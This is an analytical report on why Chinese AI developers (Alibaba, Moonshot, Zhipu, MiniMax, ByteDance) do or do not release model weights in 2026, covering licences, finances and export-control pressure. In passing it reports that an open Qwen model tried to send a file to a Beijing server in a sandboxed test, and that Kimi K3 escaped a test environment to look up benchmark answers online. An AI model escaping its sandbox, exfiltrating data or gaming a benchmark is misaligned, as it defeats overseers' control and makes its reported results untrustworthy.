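Cheng's article explains how this is supposed to work. Developers try each new release and report its faults, which helps the Qwen team improve the next one. Businesses and universities pick whichever model size suits them and build on it. Once their products are in use, some buy related services from Alibaba Cloud.

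Releasing weights does not guarantee Alibaba cloud revenue, because users can run the models elsewhere. Suppose a start-up builds a customer-service product on a free Qwen model. If the model were closed, the start-up would pay Alibaba for every token. With the weights, it needs chips instead. If it rents them from Alibaba, the company replaces token revenue with cloud revenue and may gain a customer who would otherwise have built on DeepSeek. If it rents them from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, Alibaba gets nothing except perhaps some useful feedback. The August licence partly addressed this by requiring large hosts of Qwen3.8-Max to reach terms with Alibaba, but it did not stop customers from renting bare machines elsewhere.

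Whether Alibaba profits from giving away model weights depends on how many downloaders become cloud customers, which is hard to find out. Cheng notes that Meta spent billions of dollars on its open Llama models and that the return is difficult to find in its accounts. Alibaba's total cloud revenue would not show how many downloaders became customers, since it combines customers who came for Qwen with those who came for data storage. In March, Alibaba's executives told staff that Qwen was the whole group's top priority and that the company had to beat the competition, which is a reason to build good models but not to give them away. The fuller argument about cloud customers comes from journalists.

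Releasing weights affects Alibaba's revenue differently for small and large models. Alibaba probably loses little API revenue when it gives away a small model, because small models sell cheaply and plenty of free ones exist. But someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop doesn't need a cloud. Hardly anyone can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model without renting servers, so an open Max model ought to bring in more cloud business per user. But it also competes with the most valuable product Alibaba sells through its API, and Cheng's article describes the flagships as the basis of Alibaba Cloud's commercial strategy. Alibaba could sensibly keep giving away small models to attract developers and charging for the large one indefinitely.

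Alibaba was short of computing power, as Zhou Jingren acknowledged at the March meeting, and a cloud company with few spare chips gains less by attracting more customers. A closed Max model also doesn't stay ahead of free models for long. Qwen3.8-27B, free to download in August, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, five points above Qwen3.7-Max in the same comparison. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.7-Max as its paid flagship only twelve weeks earlier. Alibaba therefore has little time to earn income from keeping a model closed, and the closure matters less to users who can wait.

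### Qwen4-Max and the return to closed weights

Alibaba continued to release weights on 26 August, when it published those of Qwen3.8-Flash, a cheaper model, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported. It opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put the model on general sale five days later. This time Alibaba promised only smaller versions for download, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

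Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as its predecessor, 2.4 trillion, so size alone does not explain why Alibaba treated the two models differently. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost at launch. The model also uses fewer tokens. On Alibaba's own Work360 test, the average cost per task fell from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba can therefore compete on price with companies that host open models, and those companies cannot undercut it by selling Qwen4-Max themselves because Alibaba has kept the weights.

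Neither Bloomberg nor Stan reports a reason for the decision. Competition is the best explanation for the August decision, but it would seem to predict the opposite here, because Moonshot had again published a strong model shortly before. Alibaba's opinion of its own product may have changed. Its charts put Qwen4-Max at 75.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. Perhaps Alibaba releases a flagship's weights when the model is clearly behind and charges for one it thinks can win. If so, openness is less likely to survive at the frontier. But this explanation rests on two decisions, and Alibaba's own figures also put Qwen4-Max far behind Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, so its lead was doubtful.

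Safety is a less convincing explanation. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks and added training to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both steps would make the weights safer to publish. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The incident was embarrassing, but it did not deter Alibaba from publishing other Qwen models.

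Government pressure is harder to rule out. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Alibaba still published Qwen3.8-Max a month later. The ministry has since proposed export controls with a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max is above that threshold, but so is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. Alibaba, as a large listed group, may be more cautious than a start-up about a draft rule, but no reporting shows that such caution influenced its decision. Its staff were reportedly arguing in January about earning money from the flagship, and that motive is enough to explain the decision.

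Alibaba kept its promise about smaller models on 4 December by publishing Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that the model scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters and three points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The index's scale has changed since the summer, so Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 52 in August, now scores 20. Qwen4-35B-A3B is a very good small model, but it is not a substitute for a flagship on the hardest work.

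Alibaba has launched seven Max models since January 2025, counting the preview and the reasoning version, and has published the weights of only one, Qwen3.8-Max. Stan's report presented the closed weights of Qwen4-Max as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, but among the Max models this is true only in comparison with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba did not commit in August to opening the next Max model, so the August release looks like a one-off decision, made in a month when several competitors were releasing the weights of models as good or better. Alibaba's policy, as far as it has one, is to open the smaller models and charge for the largest, and this policy has remained in place after the resignations, the reorganisation and the August exception.

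Alibaba could still publish the weights of Qwen4-Max after a successor replaces it, which would count as a delayed release. But as of August 2026, it had not later released the weights of any earlier Max model.

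## Moonshot AI: releasing the weights of a near-frontier model

Moonshot AI has twice released the weights of a flagship model that ranked among the world's three best at launch. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, then did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn. DeepSeek's open models were further behind the frontier, and Alibaba did not release the weights of the model it thought could win. Moonshot's releases are therefore the closest test so far of whether a Chinese developer will keep releasing weights near the frontier.

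### How close K3 came

K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, while the next-best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3's score was therefore closer to the top score than to GLM-5.2's. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50, up from two in early June.

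On some kinds of work, the gap was wider than the three-point difference suggests. In GDPval-AA, a test of office work that rates models by comparing their answers in pairs, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1668 and Fable 5 at 1760. Under the usual formula, K3's answer would beat Fable 5's about 37% of the time. Moonshot's own results, in *Kimi K3*, show almost no gap in coding, with K3 scoring 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, between Fable 5 at 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3 had roughly caught up on the work that most paying customers wanted, but not on the hardest reasoning.

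### The licence

Moonshot introduced its own version of the MIT licence with Kimi K2 in July 2025, adding one condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had the same thresholds, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. Anyone could host these models and keep all the income.

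K3's licence keeps the display rule and adds a condition for hosts. Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to a language model, for example through an API, with control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company runs such a business, and it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. All of the group's revenue counts, not just revenue from K3.

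The definition of a host excludes businesses that build the model into particular features of their own product and businesses that only relay requests to a model running elsewhere. Moonshot also exempts purely internal use, and use through its own products or through hosts it has certified. The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Use of K3 | What it owes Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with $5 billion in annual revenue and no hosting business | Staff use it internally | Nothing |
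| App maker earning $2 million a month | Built into a writing app | Nothing |
| App maker earning $25 million a month | Built into a writing app | Must display "Kimi K3" |
| Host earning $8 million a year | Sells API access | Nothing |
| Host earning $30 million a year | Sells API access | Needs an agreement first |
| Cloud company earning $1 billion a year | Built into its own office app | Needs an agreement first |

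The cloud company in the last row doesn't sell access to K3, but it needs an agreement for any commercial use of K3 because it hosts other models. Alibaba's threshold for hosts of Qwen3.8-Max was looser, at $50 million a year from that business alone.

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Even so, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of an ordinary open model usually undercut each other, so the matching prices suggest that many had already reached terms with Moonshot, though they may have copied its price list on the first day.

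A customer who uses a Kimi model through a host can also have fewer rights than someone who downloads it. Databricks, an American data company, forbids its customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to build competing AI systems. K3's licence has no such rule. The ban protects Moonshot more than Databricks, so it probably comes from an agreement between them.

This licence puts K3 at step 2 of the scale, restricted release. A hospital or university can use the model about as freely as one under the MIT licence, but for a large host it is closer to a product that Moonshot supplies on negotiated terms. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

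### Why Moonshot publishes

Moonshot's founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has explained his reasons for releasing weights much less fully than DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. People's Daily reported him as saying that developers around the world were using Chinese open models as a yardstick and that foreign institutions were studying them. This describes a benefit of openness but does not commit Moonshot to further releases. The company is similarly general about K3, giving research, deployment and further innovation as the purposes of the release.

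According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap for coding. About a year later, K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Releasing K3's weights also helped Moonshot reach customers it could not serve itself. Moonshot stopped accepting new users on the evening of 19 July, three days after K3's launch, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Once the weights were out, other companies could run K3 on their own chips for customers Moonshot had to turn away, and for those who would never have sent their data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot lost little by letting these companies serve either group, and under the new licence it could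 ask them for a share of the income.

### Revenue and funding

Moonshot's income grew quickly in 2026, but from a low base. Its annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and usage income projected over a year, passed $100 million after the release of Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). It passed $300 million in mid-June, according to a figure Moonshot gave potential investors. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) attributes that figure to a person at an institution close to the company. The API brought in more than 70% of revenue, and that share was rising.

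Investors valued Moonshot far more highly than its sales alone would justify. Its valuation was $18 billion in the spring. In July it raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, well above its original fundraising target of $1 billion to $2 billion. That account comes from ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. A source cited in Jiang's *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026) put the valuation at $30 billion. By early August, Moonshot had reportedly opened another round at a $50 billion valuation and planned to list in Hong Kong as early as 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

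At a $35 billion valuation, investors were paying about 117 times Moonshot's annualised revenue in mid-June. They were paying for expected growth, and K3 had just made the company famous. For such a start-up, releasing a model's weights can bring in more money from investors than it loses in sales. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, more than eleven years of revenue at the June rate. But Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, points out that open-weight AI still loses money, and a listed company has to report its losses regularly to shareholders who can sell at any time.

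### Openness against income

Moonshot's main business is selling API access, and every company that hosts a Kimi model competes with it. Interconnected argues that under the older licences, other companies captured revenue that might have gone to the developer. With K3's licence, Moonshot is trying to recover some of that revenue while keeping the publicity that openness brings.

Collecting revenue from hosts makes Moonshot easier for the US government to regulate, as Interconnected points out. A host used to be able to download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on export controls, doubts that American courts would let the government forbid this, because downloading published weights might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is easier to forbid, because the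 US Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions would bar Americans from doing business with Moonshot at all.

An American ban on such contracts might not stop companies from running K3 internally, since they need no agreement and could argue that they were only using published information. But large American hosts would have to drop the model, and Moonshot would lose their payments along with many of the users who can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves. By charging hosts, Moonshot has made its most promising new source of income depend partly on the American government, whose officials were already discussing sanctions when K3 came out.

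### Why Beijing's tolerance surprised observers

Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote on X on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had predicted since DeepSeek's R1 that the government would eventually force Chinese developers to close their models.

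Webster infers from the release that Chinese officials found the risk acceptable, because the government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, by law or by other means, and did not. One possible reason is that few people can use a model of this size. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has enough computing power, already has stronger models.

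The government may also not have made up its mind. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July that regulators had not previously had to consider what foreigners might extract from an open Chinese model. If so, the release of K3 does not show that Beijing had settled on a policy, even though the state news agency Xinhua praised the model two days after the weights came out. Schaefer guessed that Beijing would eventually let companies launch a model as a service at once but require a security review before they published the weights.

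### What changed with K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of its next flagship, K3.1 Pro, about 12 days after launch, compared with 11 days for K3, so there was no sign of the longer wait that Schaefer had in mind. State media welcomed this release too. In late November, an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Chinese open models and opened with the K3.1 Pro release.

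Moonshot again used its own licence, listed as "kimi-k3.1-pro" in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, rather than the modified MIT licence it had used for K2. It cut its API price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can still charge for speed when the weights are free, and Moonshot also began selling a version that runs two to three times as fast, mostly at double the price.

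Moonshot made its biggest change before release, in the training. It removed material related to cyberattacks so that the published model would not extend what freely available models could do, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
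|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro would have done better than DeepSeek's open model on this test without the cuts, but it did slightly worse with them. On that result alone, the cuts would have moved it from L2 to L1 under the rules DeepSeek posted in December, so it would have needed only the ordinary assessment. Moonshot had apparently applied a similar principle six weeks earlier, without publishing any tiers.

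The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, though, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure critics, since K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Even so, Moonshot has trained a version of its flagship with stronger hacking skills than the one it released. A developer could widen that gap over time and still truthfully say that it releases its flagship.

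### Why other developers may choose differently

Moonshot's two releases rule out the simplest prediction, that Chinese developers would stop releasing weights as soon as their models came close to the best American ones. But Moonshot has not yet had the best model. K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October were each three points behind the leader. (The scores themselves are not comparable across those months. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives K3 only 44.) A customer willing to pay for the best model would have gone to Anthropic both times, so Moonshot did not give up a monopoly by releasing the weights.

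The release of K3.1 Pro is also weaker evidence than the release of a new model would be, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, and K3 was already public. Moonshot gave away three months of further work, which was considerable but not the whole cost of a flagship. Its next model trained from scratch will be a harder test, especially if the company has listed on a stock exchange by then.

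Most other developers also have less to gain from openness than Moonshot did. Moonshot had too few chips to serve its users, had no cloud business to promote and needed to impress investors in a funding round. Alibaba can reach customers through its own cloud, and it closed Qwen4-Max within two weeks of the K3.1 Pro release. DeepSeek is nearer to Moonshot's position, but its licences have become looser as its models improved, while Moonshot's have become stricter. If other start-ups follow Moonshot, users will still be able to download near-frontier models, but companies that host them for others will increasingly have to pay.

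## Zhipu and MiniMax: open release by listed companies

Moonshot AI was still private when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it may find openness harder to justify once it has public shareholders. Two of its competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, are already listed. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, was the first maker of large language models to list in Hong Kong, according to the local newspaper The Standard. MiniMax, from Shanghai, listed on 9 January 2026. Both have published the weights of flagship models, and as listed companies they must also publish their accounts.

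### What the accounts show

The figures below come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same title (2026). Zhipu reports in yuan, which this report converts to dollars at Zhipu's own rate of about 6.72 to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
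| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Revenue from the API and related services | $123 million | $74 million |
| Other revenue | $19 million, from models installed on customers' own machines | $43 million, from apps such as Hailuo AI |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss, without share-based pay and similar items | $292 million | $293 million |

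Both companies spent more than twice their revenue on research. Selling access to their models covers little of this, because most of the income goes to the computing needed to answer requests. After those costs, Zhipu kept 24.6% of its API revenue, or about $30 million, which is less than a tenth of its research budget. MiniMax kept 17.9% of all its revenue, or about $21 million.

Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan ($683 million) in 2025 and 2.96 billion the year before, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). It expects to become profitable but has not said when, as Mo, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters. MiniMax's net loss for 2025 was larger, at $1.87 billion, but its net losses from before the listing are a poor guide to its spending. In the first half of 2025, for instance, $254 million of its $402 million loss came from revaluing shares and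 other financial liabilities. The adjusted loss is a better guide, and at its early 2026 rate, MiniMax's $1.32 billion in cash would last about 27 months.

Neither company reports what it gains or loses by publishing weights. Training costs the same either way, so the main cost of publishing is sales lost to other hosts and to people who run the model themselves, which do not appear in accounts. Zhipu's results are evidence that some customers will pay for a model they can download. Its API revenue was 28 times what it had been a year earlier, and it doubled its average API price between January and late August. A chip shortage may have kept other hosts from undercutting it.

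The part of Zhipu's business that shrank was sales of models that customers install themselves, which fell by 20%. Free weights compete most directly with these sales, since a bank with good engineers can install a published model without buying anything. Zhipu instead attributes the fall to its own decisions to sell fewer software licences and be more selective about customers. Zhipu's financial accounts are consistent with both explanations.

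### Why Zhipu opened its flagship

Zhipu kept the weights of its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's director of product and generative AI strategy, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had made the management realise that a company could become famous by opening its model and still earn money through its API and partnerships. In the interview, which Cheung and Wang quote, Li's advice was to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it".

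Li's other reason was American customers' distrust of Chinese APIs. Li said a Chinese company that wanted those customers had to be open, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API". Open weights let buyers run the model themselves instead of using the company's API.

The growth in API revenue fits the argument about fame, though Zhipu's models also improved a lot in the same months. The argument about distrust is harder to assess. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, so many foreign customers pay a Chinese developer directly. But that figure includes its consumer apps and covers more than 230 countries and regions, and MiniMax doesn't report US revenue separately. Zhipu has been expanding in Southeast Asia, but China was still its main market in the spring, according to Mo and colleagues.

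An October deal is better evidence for Li's view. Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 on its cloud service Bedrock and agreed to pay Zhipu a share based on usage, according to a headline listed alongside 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). American customers could buy a Chinese model from an American company, and Zhipu earned money from people who might never have signed up for its own API. This income is also attractive because Amazon supplies the chips.

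Publicity matters less to a company that is already well known, and Zhipu's platform had more than 7.4 million users by late August. In its half-year results, Zhipu gives two reasons for releasing weights that could outlast its need for attention: wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks, and outsiders can't examine a model's safety without openness. The feedback argument is weaker, because people who run a GLM model on a private server send nothing back to Zhipu unless they choose to, whereas Zhipu can observe what happens on its own API.

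### The wait for GLM weights

Zhipu released six versions of its main model in about eleven months: GLM-4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 32 to 60, level with Kimi K3 in August. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, which Zhipu improved in a month through more post-training, mainly on long tasks.

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Zhipu said the model's hacking abilities had improved faster than it expected. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier overall, but found it more capable in cyber tasks than any other open-weight model the centre had evaluated. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited software flaws from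 start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The rules DeepSeek posted in December would have required at least the ethics committee's approval for such a model.

To manage these risks, before publishing a model's weights, Zhipu has security teams attack the model and invites outside specialists to assess its most dangerous abilities. It gives only verified researchers and institutions access to the most sensitive abilities. Zhipu presents this procedure as permanent and says outside assessors will have a larger role as its models improve. This makes a delay between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights a normal part of each launch.

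Zhipu added a stage to its release process with GLM-5.4. On 23 November it opened the model to subscribers of its coding service and said the API would follow after a safety assessment. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu planned to open the weights "responsibly" but gave no date. It also said a significantly larger model would appear soon.

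The extra stage could protect the public, since Zhipu can watch how subscribers use a model and still withdraw it. It also gives Zhipu a period in which nobody else can sell the model. Two weeks of exclusive sales are worth little, but the period would matter more if it grew by a few weeks with each launch, because flagships last only about three months.

### MiniMax's licences

MiniMax changed its licence before it changed the timing of its releases. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that MiniMax released M2 in late 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and that M2 was then the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. In February 2026, MiniMax used a modified MIT licence for M2.5, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5*. M2.7, launched in March, had a new licence that restricted commercial use.

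Developers complained about the licence, and Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied on Hugging Face. Lee wrote that the licence was an attempt to balance open-source values with "business sustainability", and that colleagues had disagreed about whether to publish the weights at all. Lee had pushed for publication and called the licence "the best outcome I could get". This account is unusually direct evidence that the restricted licence was a compromise between people at MiniMax who wanted to release the model and people who wanted to keep it closed.

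MiniMax did not loosen its terms with M3, the flagship it launched on 1 June. It offered the model through its API first and promised the weights within ten days, The Decoder reported. MiniMax chose a non-commercial licence, which NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* lists among the model's terms. VentureBeat had told readers to expect an open-source licence that would let businesses download and adapt the model for free. A small company can build Kimi K3 into a paid app for free under Moonshot's licence, but it would need separate permission to do the same with M3. M3 therefore belongs near the bottom of step 2 of the scale, restricted release.

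The licence gave MiniMax little power over prices. It launched M3's API at about twice the price of M2.7 and halved the price within a week, according to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*. A non-commercial licence can stop other hosts from selling M3 more cheaply, but customers can still use another developer's cheaper model.

In July 2026 MiniMax said it would keep releasing the weights of its frontier models. That summer it released the weights of H3, a video model. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported that the company published the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October. MiniMax had put a preview of the model online 25 days earlier, on 28 September. Neither H3 nor M3.1 Flash was a new flagship language model, so the July promise remained untested until M4.

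### M4

MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores 47 on the current version of the index, and MiniMax's M3 scored 19. M4 solved 33% of tasks on a test of programming across whole code repositories, ahead of GLM-5.4 at 28%, Qwen4-Max at 26% and Kimi at 25%, though Kimi led on Terminal-Bench. M4 cost $1.74 per index task, compared with $3.68 for Kimi. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said on 6 December that M4 might be the best model in China.

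MiniMax intends to publish M4's weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). For now, Artificial Analysis lists M4 as closed, but some of the Chinese press already calls it open source. ITBear科技资讯's *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利与M4开源*, for instance, treats the release as done and says its commercial purpose is to get developers abroad used to MiniMax's architecture and tools.

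MiniMax's head of AI safety told the *South China Morning Post* that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). These algorithms are candidates for future standards, and some candidates turn out to be weak, so the result doesn't show that M4 can break the encryption that banks use today. It is still a good reason to test the model before giving it to everyone. MiniMax has also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved research institutions, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026).

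If MiniMax publishes the M4 weights it now sells access to, M4 will resemble Kimi K3.1 Pro, another flagship model whose developer weakened its hacking skills before release. The strongest version would stay with MiniMax and a few approved institutions. Official approval may also affect when the weights are released, because MOFCOM's October proposal would require companies to register some technology exports in advance.

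### The reports of a move to licensed models

Reports appeared in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories planned to move from open release to licensed models. "Licensed" can mean that a developer puts the weights online for anyone but requires large commercial users to sign an agreement and pay. It can also mean that the developer gives the weights only to customers who have signed an agreement, in which case the model is no longer open-weight.

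The reports were right about the milder change, but MiniMax had already made it by restricting commercial use of M2.7 in the spring and of M3 in June. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July with new conditions for hosts, and Alibaba attached similar conditions to Qwen3.8-Max in August.

The actions of Zhipu and MiniMax since July do not fit the stronger meaning. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download in August, weeks after MOFCOM had called it in to discuss limits on advanced models. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash the same way in October. Under the stronger meaning, Zhipu would also be returning to a business it has been leaving, the sale of licensed software that customers run on their own machines. Such sales fell from 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 13.5% a year later. Its agreement with Amazon suggests income from companies that host its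 models, which is compatible with letting anyone download the weights.

This picture could still change, depending on whether Zhipu and MiniMax release the weights of GLM-5.4 and M4. Both have promised to do so, but neither has committed to a date, and a developer that promises to publish after a safety review can decide when the review is complete.

### What shareholders have rewarded

Investors had good reason to be unhappy with MiniMax. Its shares listed at HK$165 and reached HK$1,330 on 18 March, after the launch of M2.7. They fell 16% on the day M3 came out and touched HK$86.8 on 25 November. 钛媒体 attributes the fall to causes including a dispute with users over a new billing system, stronger competition and the end in July of a lock-up on 49% of the shares. JPMorgan cut its target price from HK$1,100 to HK$400, and Citi expressed concern about MiniMax's ability to keep users and make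 money from M3.

M3 already had a non-commercial licence, so businesses were not getting it free. That makes Citi's concern about making money hard to read as an argument against free weights. Angry shareholders are also unlikely to have caused the restrictions. MiniMax began restricting commercial use with M2.7, whose launch took the shares to their peak, and in July, while the shares were falling, it promised to keep publishing weights.

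Shareholders would find it hard to impose a policy on MiniMax. The company has weighted voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others, and Yan is both chairman and chief executive. Investors can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for MiniMax to raise money by issuing new ones, but this is weaker pressure than a vote.

Zhipu's investors have responded mainly to its ability to raise prices. China Daily (2026) reported that Zhipu missed analysts' revenue forecasts in its first annual results and lost 4.7 billion yuan, more than the 3.76 billion they had expected. The shares still rose by as much as 35% that day, according to Particle.news' *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*. Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% in one quarter while demand grew about fivefold, and a JPMorgan analyst took the increase as a sign that customers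 were paying for quality. Anyone could download Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, yet the shares rose again by more than 5% on news that Amazon would share its revenue from the model with Zhipu.

There is therefore little sign that shareholders have pushed either company towards closing its models. MiniMax has moved towards restricted licences because it needs to earn money, but by Lee's account that pressure came from inside the company. Zhipu has found a way to charge at least one large host, and its investors approved. Being listed probably matters most through its effect on the price of new capital. On 3 December the stock market valued MiniMax at HK$46.7 billion (刘, 2026, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*). That is about $6 billion, or 26 times its annualised revenue for the first half of the year, whereas Moonshot's private investors had paid about 117 times revenue in July. At that price MiniMax would raise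 much less on the fame of an open model than Moonshot did, so it has more reason to charge the companies that use its models.

M4's licence will show how strong that reason is, because a safety evaluation can explain why the weights come out weeks after the service, but not a ban on commercial use.

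## ByteDance and Meta: keeping the best models closed

Zhipu and MiniMax have both published the weights of flagship models, even though each lost more than twice its revenue in the first half of 2026. Perhaps developers publish weights because they need the attention, and will stop once they can afford to. ByteDance (owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin) and Meta (owner of Facebook and Instagram) are good tests of this idea because both can fund AI from their other businesses. Both keep their best models closed, but ByteDance never opened its flagship language models, while Meta spent years arguing for open release.

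### ByteDance

ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both its chatbot and the main models behind it, which its Seed research department builds. In February 2026 it offered Doubao-Seed-2.0 through the chatbot and the API of its cloud business, Volcano Engine (TechNode, 2026). Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and a lighter version, Turbo, followed on the same API on 23 June (Deep News, *Doubao AI Model 2.1 Launches with Over 10x Token Usage Growth*). Cheung and Wang cite Doubao as evidence that China's technology elite is divided over open weights.

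The models ByteDance gives away are smaller or more specialised. In 2025 it released Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter language model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, VentureBeat reported. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* also lists Seed-Coder, for programming, and UI-TARS-1.5, which interprets what is on a computer screen. ByteDance is therefore at step 4 of the scale, partial release, where Alibaba has been since November.

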